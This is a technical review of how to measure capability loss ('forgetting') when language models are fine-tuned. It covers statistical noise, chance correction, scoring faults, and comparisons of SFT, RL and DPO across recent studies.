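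The noise also affects totals, though less. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the base model's score between runs is √(100 × 0.25) = 5 questions, or 1 point. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests models on counting objects in images, treats two single runs as different only if their scores are more than 1.96 × σ × √2 apart, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For σ = 1 point, the threshold is 2.8 points, so the 3-point drop exceeds it.

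The drop therefore passes the test against noise between runs but narrowly fails the test against the paired standard error. The first test checks whether the model got worse at these 500 questions, and the second checks whether it got worse at questions of this kind. Wang calls the variation between runs "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". In his example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets a random 50 right while the other gets a random 52. Even if each model repeated its answers perfectly, the second would not be reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

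Noise floors differ widely between studies, even at a temperature of 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) repeated tests at this setting and found that between 0.7% and 2.7% of items ever changed. *WatchPoint* (2026), which has models write web software, used the same setting, and results changed between two runs on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.4% of all answers changed, but the number of changed answers per model ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Developers therefore can't safely apply a noise floor measured on one model or test to another.

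In the audit by Chen, Qian and colleagues, rewording prompts without changing their meaning produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as repeated runs. The developer in the example should therefore ask both models the questions in several wordings. If the tuned model does worse only with the original wording, it has probably lost little mathematical ability.

Training is partly random, so fine-tuning the same base model on the same legal questions with another random seed (the number that sets, for example, the order of the data) produces a slightly different model. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, the pairs differed significantly more often than chance would predict, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, less often. To show that the legal data damage the model's mathematical ability, the developer would have to repeat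 the fine-tuning with several seeds.

### Reducing the noise

The developer can make a model's score less noisy by sampling several answers to each question and using the share of correct ones as the score. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two samples per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half. More samples can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen.

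Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured a smaller benefit on a programming test, where repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 23%. But Zhou studied the scores of single models. When two similar models are compared on the same questions, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out, and prediction noise makes up more of what remains. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and an unpaired test, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points. A paired test lowers it to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 if the scores are also averaged over many answers.

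In the running example, if the tuned model's answers vary as much as the base model's, prediction noise accounts for about 0.100 of the paired variance of 0.129. Ten answers per question from each model would cut that noise to 0.010 and the standard error from 1.6 to 0.9 points. A loss of 3 points would then be more than three standard errors. The developer has to average the answers to each question first, because treating each model's 5,000 answers as independent questions would make the result look far more certain than it is.

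Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get stable answers. If a model gives the correct answer to a true-or-false question with probability 0.51, it always gets the question right at temperature 0. If fine-tuning lowers that probability even slightly, to 0.49, the model always gets it wrong. For true-or-false questions spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, a temperature of 0 also triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If a multiple-choice test doesn't require written working, the developer can avoid sampling and use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

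### Correcting for lucky guesses

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) count lost and gained answers separately, reasoning that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. Their forgetting score F is the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and their backward transfer score BT is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. In the running example, F is 8% and BT is 5%. The change in accuracy always equals BT minus F.

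On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes come from guessing. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Let a be its accuracy. A guess is wrong with probability (k − 1)/k and right with probability 1/k, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers:

share of lucky guesses = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

An answer lost by chance is a lucky guess before fine-tuning followed by an error after it. Harmon and colleagues treat the two as independent and multiply their shares:

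F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

For backward transfer, the error comes first and the lucky guess second:

BT_chance = (1 − a_before) × (1 − a_after)/(k − 1)

BT_true = max(BT − BT_chance, 0)

The two chance terms are equal, so guessing inflates both counts by the same amount and does not affect the net change. If the test in the running example had four options per question, each chance term would be 0.40 × 0.43/3, or 5.7%. Chance-adjusted forgetting would be 2.3%, and backward transfer would be 0, because the 5% of answers gained is less than the 5.7% expected from guessing alone.

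Harmon and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. The share of lucky guesses before training is 0.20/3, or 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 30% gives a chance term of 2%, and subtracting that from raw forgetting gives chance-adjusted forgetting of 8%. Harmon and colleagues instead report "only about 6%", which doesn't follow from their formula.

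The independence assumption causes a larger problem. The formula uses the error rate over all questions, but a model that guessed an answer correctly before fine-tuning may well guess again afterwards, and is then much more likely than average to be wrong. Suppose a model doesn't change at all. It always answers 73.3% of the questions correctly and guesses among four options on the rest, so it scores 80%. Between two runs it goes from right to wrong on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the questions. The formula subtracts only 0.20 × 0.20/3, or 1.3%, which leaves 3.7% as apparent forgetting.

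As a check, Harmon and colleagues calculated a version of the measure that counts only questions on which two runs agree, both before and after training. In the invented case with 100 coin-flip questions, this would reduce the false forgetting of an unchanged model from 5% to about 1.5%. The two measures were highly correlated across the many parts of their tests, which supports comparisons between models and between subjects, but one measure could still be consistently too high. They ran every test with at least three seeds, so one could also compare runs of the base model with each other. The developer in the running example needs that comparison if the test uses free-form answers, because the formula requires a k and such a test has none.

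### Temporal forgetting

Counting every answer that was ever right makes the noise problem worse. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, once with RL and once with SFT. They saved eight checkpoints in each run and tested each at temperature 0. They call a question temporally forgotten if an earlier checkpoint answered it correctly but the final one did not.

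Li and colleagues' abstract describes their main figures, 6.4% to 56.1%, as the share of the final model's wrong answers that were right at some earlier checkpoint. However, their definition and tables give these figures as shares of all the questions in a test. Shares of the wrong answers alone would be higher. In the run with the 56.1% figure, the final model got 74.7% of the questions wrong, so some earlier checkpoint had correctly answered three quarters of the questions it missed.

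The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. A model that knows nothing and guesses afresh at every checkpoint has a probability of 0.75⁸, or 10%, of never being right in eight attempts. It is therefore "ever correct" on 90% of the questions. Since its final checkpoint gets 25% right, it has "forgotten" the other 65%. All six of the runs by Li and colleagues fall below both figures:

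| GPQA-Diamond | Final checkpoint | Ever correct | "Forgotten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 33.8% | 74.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RL | 26.8% | 72.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 13.1% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | 32.8% | 71.7% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | 30.8% | 79.8% | 49.0% |
| Independent guessing | 25.0% | 90.0% | 65.0% |

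At temperature 0 the models didn't pick answers at random, but when a model gives several options similar probabilities, a small change in its weights can change its answer. Successive checkpoints probably gave related answers, which would explain why the real figures are lower than those for independent guessing. The GPQA-Diamond results are therefore not evidence that the models had ever learned the answers counted as forgotten.

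Li and colleagues also compared published fine-tuned models with their base models. DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 36.9% on GPQA-Diamond against 35.4% for its base model, yet 15.7% of all questions went from right to wrong. Guessing could account for this loss, because an unchanged model that scored 35.4% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest would also see about 16% of questions go from right to wrong between two runs. On MATH-500, where a model has to produce the answer itself, DeepScaleR lost only 2.4%.

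Unstable answers might explain the temporal forgetting of 6.4% to 29.8% that Li and colleagues report on MATH-500, though guessing among options can't. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem at each of eight checkpoints, there is a 94% chance that it solves the problem at least once, and a 64% chance that the problem counts as "forgotten" because the model solves it earlier but fails at the last checkpoint. A fair control would be to sample eight answers from one checkpoint and count forgetting in the same way.

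Another of their experiments comes closer to such a control. They sampled 64 answers per problem from the final checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B, and then 64 spread over all eight checkpoints. Using all eight raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by about 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by about 4 on the 2025 AIME. Both methods had 64 attempts per problem, so the gain doesn't come from extra tries. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about six problems in 2024 and one in 2025. Earlier checkpoints may also give more varied answers, in which case the gain would not show that training had erased particular solutions.

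### Scoring faults

Repeating a test doesn't help if the scoring program makes the same mistake every time. Most scoring programs search the model's text for an answer in a particular form. Harmon and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to end with a line such as "Answer: B". They also had to forbid lower-case letters, asterisks and extra punctuation, because the program could otherwise miss a correct answer.

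Fine-tuning can change how a model presents its answers. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that models trained on programming sometimes stored the correct option in a variable and printed it with a line of code. When the options were numbers, OpenCodeReasoner models answered with the number instead of the option's letter. To correct for such cases, the researchers used another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the answers. The general pattern stayed the same, but apparent forgetting shrank for one outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The extractor was also given the correct answer, which might lead it to count too many responses as correct, so it would be sensible to check a sample of its decisions by hand.

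The form of the prompt can also make a model appear to have lost capabilities. Harmon and colleagues tested models that had received further pre-training on code or mathematics. They first used no examples and a chat template, which surrounds a question with the markers used in a model's conversational training. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers instead showed them a few solved questions to demonstrate the format. The researchers call this apparent loss "specious forgetting".

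Fine-tuning can also make a model write longer solutions, so a length limit that never affected the base model may cut the tuned model off before it reaches its answer. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,768 tokens, which was always enough. The developer should use the same limit for both models and count how many answers reach it. Changing the limit between runs makes scores harder to compare even when the model stays the same. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* bases one of its noise estimates on a run limited to 1,024 tokens on most tasks and a later run with higher limits, and acknowledges that the estimate mixes the effect of the limit with ordinary noise.

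A score far below chance is a warning sign that the grading program may be missing answers. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model that Li and colleagues used scored 3.0% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 0.6% to 55.6% after RL. Most likely, the program couldn't read many of the base model's answers, and the model learned in part how to present them. After SFT, it still scored below chance on GPQA-Diamond, at 13.1%, so some of the 52.0% it had "forgotten" may have been answers that the program missed.

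Developers who find a scoring fault should rescore every answer from both models. If they reread only the 40 lost answers and find that 10 were correct after all, the net loss seems to shrink from 15 to 5. But some of the 200 base-model answers that the program marked wrong may also have been correct, and counting those would increase the net loss again.

Some users need the exact format, for example because their software reads the answers, so a model that stops following it has become worse for them. The developer can report two scores, one that requires the format and one that accepts a correct answer in any form. If the base model scores 300 by both rules, and the tuned model scores 285 by the strict rule and 299 by the lenient one, fine-tuning has mostly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions and barely affected its mathematical ability.

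## How much do language models forget, and does the training method matter?

Estimates of how much a language model forgets during fine-tuning range from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points. Researchers measure forgetting in different ways, which explains part of the spread, but large differences in how they train their models seem to explain more of it.

### The earlier picture

Yun Luo and colleagues first posted *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* in 2023, and later papers often cite it as evidence that forgetting is severe. Harmon and colleagues summarise its main result as a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They list several other studies that found severe forgetting, but also one in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by training on preferences lowered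 MMLU scores by only about 2%.

Researchers still find large losses in newer models. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 10.7 percentage points on CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 points in general capabilities after SFT. Such losses can also make the new skill less useful. MathIF, a test in that paper, adds conditions to mathematics problems, such as writing only in lower-case letters, so a model that has learned the mathematics but no longer follows instructions fails the question.

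### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues tested whether models that developers release show the same damage. They compared nearly 30 models with their versions from before a training stage, on 12 benchmarks divided into about 100 subjects. They call forgetting low if, after the correction for guessing, fewer than 10% of the questions go from right to wrong, moderate if 10% to 20% do, and high if more than 20% do.

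Further pre-training on code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting, spread evenly across areas of knowledge, and brought little improvement outside the new subject. The mathematics models forgot more than the code models. Instruction tuning also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it made the models considerably better at mathematics. Models that went straight from pre-training to reasoning training, in which they learn to write out long chains of reasoning, gained even more in mathematics and logic. They forgot little overall, but they lost a moderate amount of general knowledge and a lot of knowledge about culture.

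For models that could already follow instructions, the effect of reasoning training depended on the amount of data. The s1.1 and LIMO models, trained on small datasets, forgot very little. Results varied with large datasets. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained only on programming, showed high forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences.

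Much of the apparent forgetting involved failures to follow instructions, as with the programming models that wrote their answers as code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which forgot far more than the other reasoning models, sometimes produced random text in several languages.

Harmon and colleagues conclude that released models forget far less than the earlier literature suggests, but the difference is smaller than their labels suggest. If a model's accuracy on MMLU falls by 10 percentage points, it must have gone from right to wrong on at least 10% of the questions. They rate the forgetting in the study by Luo and colleagues as high, yet on their own scale a 10-point loss could count as moderate, or even low after the correction for guessing.

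"Moderate" forgetting can also be a large share of what a model knew. A model can only forget answers that it knew in the first place, and Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions it knew as

F_max = (k × a_before − 1)/(k − 1)

where k is the number of options and a_before the accuracy before training. For a model that scores 60% on a four-option test, this is (2.4 − 1)/3, or about 47%. If 15% of all questions then go from right to wrong after the correction, the model has lost about a third of the answers it knew.

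Averaging the weights from before and after training is a cheap remedy, since it needs no old data and no more training:

merged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Harmon and colleagues tried mixing the old weights back into the tuned model for three models with 7 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, even a small share of the old weights made the tuned model worse, and for OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but lost a moderate number of the answers the tuned model had got right. The method only works if the weights halfway between two good models also make a good model, and Harmon and colleagues suspect their pairs had drifted too far apart. They also merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier researchers often merged eight or more.

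### Changes that accuracy tests miss

CapTrack, the test suite Thede and colleagues built for their wider definition of forgetting, draws on 28 benchmarks and about 19,300 test items. Besides knowledge and reasoning, it measures how well a model handles other languages and reworded questions, uses tools, cites sources and follows instructions over several turns of a conversation. It also measures whether the model refuses unsafe requests and how long and heavily formatted its answers are. Other language models score the answers for 14 of its 52 measures. When Thede and colleagues compared ten of these judges, the measured changes typically differed by only about 1 percentage point from one judge to another.

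They fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. Each SFT run used 60,000 examples, half of them from the new domain. These are some of the changes after SFT on the legal data:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant points covered | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
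| Use of formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

The models changed most in style, in multilingual ability (which fell by as much as 29.4% in the Llama models), and in how they handled tasks with missing information. The Gemma models complied with such tasks 54.9% less because they had started to refuse them. Refusing can be sensible if the task leaves out something essential, but the loss of multilingual ability is harder to justify.

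Thede and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT, with an average change of −2.7% compared with −12.7% under matched training conditions. Applying DPO after SFT also restored some of what SFT had damaged. In the Llama models, for example, the loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

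Replacing the legal data with Tulu 3, a general-purpose dataset of the same size, didn't consistently reduce forgetting, so the narrow subject was not the main cause. Merging the fine-tuned model with the old one reduced forgetting, as did LoRA, but both gave up some of the improvement on legal tasks. Putting more weight on the old model, or using a lower LoRA rank, preserved more of the old abilities but made that improvement smaller.

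The studies disagree about how model size affects forgetting. Harmon et al. mostly found less forgetting in larger models, while Thede et al. found no consistent pattern between 4 and 80 billion parameters. Harmon et al. cite a study by Luo et al. as finding that forgetting got worse with size, but Shenfeld et al. cite the same study for the opposite claim. When Shenfeld et al. fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, the larger models started with better general abilities but still lost them as they learned the chemistry.

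### Tracking forgetting in a production pipeline

The information company Thomson Reuters has adapted two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, for legal, tax and journalistic work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, in which several of the CapTrack researchers took part. The team changed all the weights instead of using a method such as LoRA, so they had to check for lost abilities. They assembled retention tests that represent the model's existing abilities and take little compute to run. They also tried not to optimise for the benchmarks themselves, because if developers repeatedly choose the checkpoint that scores best on a test, the final score on that test will overstate the model's ability.

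Their pipeline has several stages, and they aim to protect existing abilities in each. A developer who runs the retention tests after every stage can see where a loss began. If the model in the running example had gone through legal pre-training, SFT and RL, and its score had fallen from 300 to 285 during SFT, the developer would know to repeat SFT.

For the final comparison, Chen, Parker and colleagues ran the original and adapted models with the same prompts, similar settings and the same grading. These are some of the scores for the large model:

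| | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Multilingual tasks | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |

Chen, Parker and colleagues say that their method almost completely eliminates forgetting. The scores support this for most abilities, but in the large model coding fell by 9% in relative terms and robustness (which they count among the safety tests) by 10%, both "moderate" losses on the CapTrack scale. In the small model, robustness improved from 48.7 to 56.3, but coding fell from 39.8 to 37.4. Because coding fell in both models, chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in the large one.

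They also give scores for Snowdon-1.0-Large, which a joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London made by training the same large Qwen model to hold different values. Its average score rose slightly, from 73.0 to 73.6, but its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2.

### Does RL forget less than SFT?

As with LoRA, a fair comparison has to match the models on how much they learned. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. For each level of accuracy on the new task, they looked for the models that had kept the most of their old performance.

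They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters on picking up a can. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, in mathematics and from GPT-4o in chemistry. The RL runs used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the rest of its group. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

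Six tests of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming measured forgetting in the language models. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on these tests barely changed with RL but fell with SFT. When SFT was used to teach mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in these scores. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their old abilities at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy on the new task.

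Chen and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

| | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
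|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On MMLU and Countdown, the model usually learned at least as much from RL as from SFT, and RL caused almost no forgetting. On IFEval, both models learned more from SFT, which may explain part of the difference in forgetting.

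Some of the SFT losses look more like changes in behavior than lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6% to exactly 0%. The model may have started to treat every request as a number puzzle.

### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. Training language models with RL is expensive, so they did most of this work on a small network that classifies images. They first trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. For the digits, it only had to get the parity right, so any even label was correct for a 4. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised the clothing.

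The best predictor of forgetting was KL(base, tuned), measured on the new task. A curve fitted to about 500 runs per method accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve. KL(tuned, base) did almost as well (R² = 0.93). The size of the change in the weights did much worse (R² of 0.34 to 0.58), even when each weight counted in proportion to its Fisher information. In the language models, KL(base, tuned) had a weaker fit (R² = 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to measurement noise.

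The prediction is useful because nobody can test every old ability of a language model, but the new task's prompts are always available. It is odd, though, that a change in the model's answers about digits predicts how much it forgets about clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism. They did find a clue in the individual training steps, since those that changed the digit answers more also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing.

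### Why on-policy training stays close to the base model

Many different models can solve the same task perfectly. Suppose the small network sees a handwritten 4 and gives the label 4 a probability of 0.3, the label 6 a probability of 0.2, the label 0 a probability of 0.1, and the odd labels 0.4 in total. With a reward of 1 for even labels and 0 for odd ones, each RL step pulls the network towards

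target(y) = p(y) × R(y) / Z

where p(y) is the current probability of label y, R(y) its reward, and Z the total probability of the correct labels. Here Z is 0.6, so the target gives the labels 4, 6 and 0 probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The odd labels disappear, but the even ones keep their proportions. KL(tuned, base) is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats.

In one of the SFT runs, the training data gave every even digit the label 0. A network that learns this is also 100% correct, but its divergence from the base network is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. (In the other order, the divergence would be infinite in both cases, because the odd labels have vanished. A real network always leaves them a little probability, and rescaling the even labels is then the closest solution in that order too.)

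Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated steps of this kind lead to the correct solution with the smallest KL(tuned, base). They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. The argument also fails if the base model never gives a correct answer, because Z is then 0.

If closeness protects old abilities, SFT on the closest correct answers should do as well as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating the ideal distribution for each digit, as in the example above, and sampling SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot even less than RL. They also used SFT to train a network on the output of an RL-trained network, and it matched RL. So the answers a model learns from matter more than the training algorithm.

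RL differs from SFT in another way, because it also makes wrong answers less probable. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, behaved like SFT. On-policy data, rather than wrong answers, therefore made the difference in this experiment. DPO doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it usually learns from ready-made pairs but caused little forgetting in the tests by Thede and colleagues. DPO and SimPO may have behaved differently because DPO scores each answer relative to the base model, which discourages large departures from it, while SimPO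 leaves out this comparison.

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation. They treat a model as a mixture of an old mode, which represents its prior knowledge, and a new one for the task. SFT minimises KL(ideal, tuned) and RL minimises KL(tuned, ideal). In their simulations, which method forgot less depended on whether the model was represented by one bell curve or two. With one curve, SFT forgot less. By the time the curve covered 90% of the new mode, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode and RL had lost 0.70. This fits the textbook reasoning that SFT has to cover everything the ideal model does, while RL can settle on one mode. With two curves, RL forgot less. It moved the new curve into place and left the old one almost untouched, while SFT took probability from the old curve, whose overlap fell by 0.12.

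*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger result for a similar model. Let β be the share of probability on the old mode. If SFT uses only new data and the two modes barely overlap, its loss is approximately −ln(1 − β). This is 1.39 at β = 0.75, 0.69 at β = 0.5, and 0 only at β = 0, so minimizing the loss removes the old mode completely, even though the model could represent both.

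In these models, old and new answers share one probability distribution, so making new answers more probable leaves less probability for the old ones. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so making a legal answer more probable doesn't directly lower the probability of a correct answer to a mathematics question. Any damage has to come through the weights used for both prompts, which the theorem doesn't include.

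*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier with shared weights and shows that SFT can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. The examples have a style as well as a meaning, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers to old questions. RL with a reward for correctness does not favour one correct style over another, so in the idealised case it avoids this damage.

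### How on-policy do the data have to be?

RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues tested whether generating them less often would be enough. When they trained a model on correct answers it had generated before training, it still forgot a great deal. When they sampled new answers from the model at the start of each epoch, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also worked almost as well as RL.

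Removing the RL penalty for moving away from the base model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little on MMLU and Countdown.

Forgetting after SFT on the base model's own correct answers is a problem for the theory of Shenfeld and colleagues. In the digit example, sampling from the base model and keeping only the correct answers gives exactly the rescaled distribution, which is the closest possible solution. SFT on these answers should therefore cause as little forgetting as the oracle did, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks after such training on MMLU.

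A likely reason is the number of possible answers. The small network chooses among only ten labels, so its training data can represent the ideal distribution well. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from practically unlimited possibilities. Two passes over those five make their exact wording more probable than thousands of alternatives that the model was equally likely to write before. Fresh samples would correct this by training the model on other wordings before the shift becomes too large.

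KL divergence was also a weaker predictor in these experiments. Across the small models, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. One Qwen model trained on MMLU diverged by only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a Llama model trained with RL on the same data diverged by 4.1 and lost 0.3 points. Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weak correlation, because divergences reached the hundreds on Countdown but stayed below 50 on MMLU. Even so, RL had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every combination of model and task.

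Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, also doubt that the divergence fully explains forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and examined its attention heads, which carry information between tokens. With SFT, the model learned the task faster but forgot more, and the training disrupted more of the base model's circuits.

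### Evidence against a simple rule

Harmon and colleagues analysed released models trained with RL and with SFT together because the two groups showed such similar patterns. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the models also differed in their data, starting points and amount of training. RL was the main difference for only a few of them. One of these, Intellect-2, forgot almost nothing, but it may hardly have changed, since it also gained little on the mathematics it was meant to learn. Another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had the worst forgetting in its group, so RL doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

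*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) challenges the on-policy explanation. It compares ordinary SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy way of learning from example answers. Developers normally choose the learning rate and other settings that score best on the new task, but both methods could forget severely when tuned this way. When the researchers also took retention into account, ordinary SFT was highly competitive with the on-policy method.

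But poor settings can't easily explain the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings and kept the best trade-offs for each method. Their lowest learning rate for SFT on language models was 0.00001, so lower rates might have done better. But Chen and colleagues used 0.000005 for their larger models, and the Llama model still lost up to 38.5 points. When they lowered the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 for SFT on a model's own earlier answers, the model forgot less but couldn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with ten passes through the data.

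Older work on game-playing agents shows that RL itself can cause severe forgetting. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards, then used RL to teach it the whole game from the start. While learning the early rooms, the agent never saw the later ones and forgot how to play them. A simulated robot that could pick up and place objects lost this skill while learning to open a drawer, which came earlier in its task.

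In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent started with a score of about 5,000 points, and plain RL lowered it. When Wołczyk and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the agent close to its original behaviour, it scored over 10,000. The penalty applied only to situations that the agent met during fine-tuning, and it failed completely in the robot and Montezuma experiments. The original agent had never learned the early stages of those tasks, so the penalty kept the new agent close to incompetent behaviour. Replaying situations from the earlier training did help.

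These agents show a limit of on-policy data. During RL training on legal questions, a language model never answers a mathematics question, just as the agents never visit the later rooms. Sampling from the model keeps its legal answers close to what they were, but the training doesn't test its mathematics.

### What would reconcile the findings

Forgetting may depend mainly on how far training has to move the model and how directly it gets there, which would explain most of these results. RL on a language model usually starts from answers that are already partly right and only changes how often the model gives each one, whereas the Montezuma agent had to learn rooms it had never seen. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause forgetting when they placed the new mode further away.

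How much a model forgets during SFT depends partly on how much the training has to change it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares models that saw a little of the new domain's data during pre-training with models that saw none. The models that saw none started with a higher loss on the domain, needed more aggressive fine-tuning to catch up, and lost more general knowledge. The choice of training answers matters for the same reason. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, SFT did the most damage to an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters when the answers came from DeepSeek R1, which writes very differently from that model. According to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, much of the pressure to change comes from "confident conflicts", where the model is sure of one token and the example contains another. Weakening the training signal at those tokens preserved more of the model's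 general abilities and kept its mathematics score within a point of the best method's.

This account would also explain why released models look better than models in experiments. Developers of released models often train on broad data mixtures, and they presumably reject checkpoints that are obviously worse at other things. The account doesn't explain why a model would lose 14 points after a small change in KL divergence, or why careful tuning helped ordinary SFT in one study but not in another.

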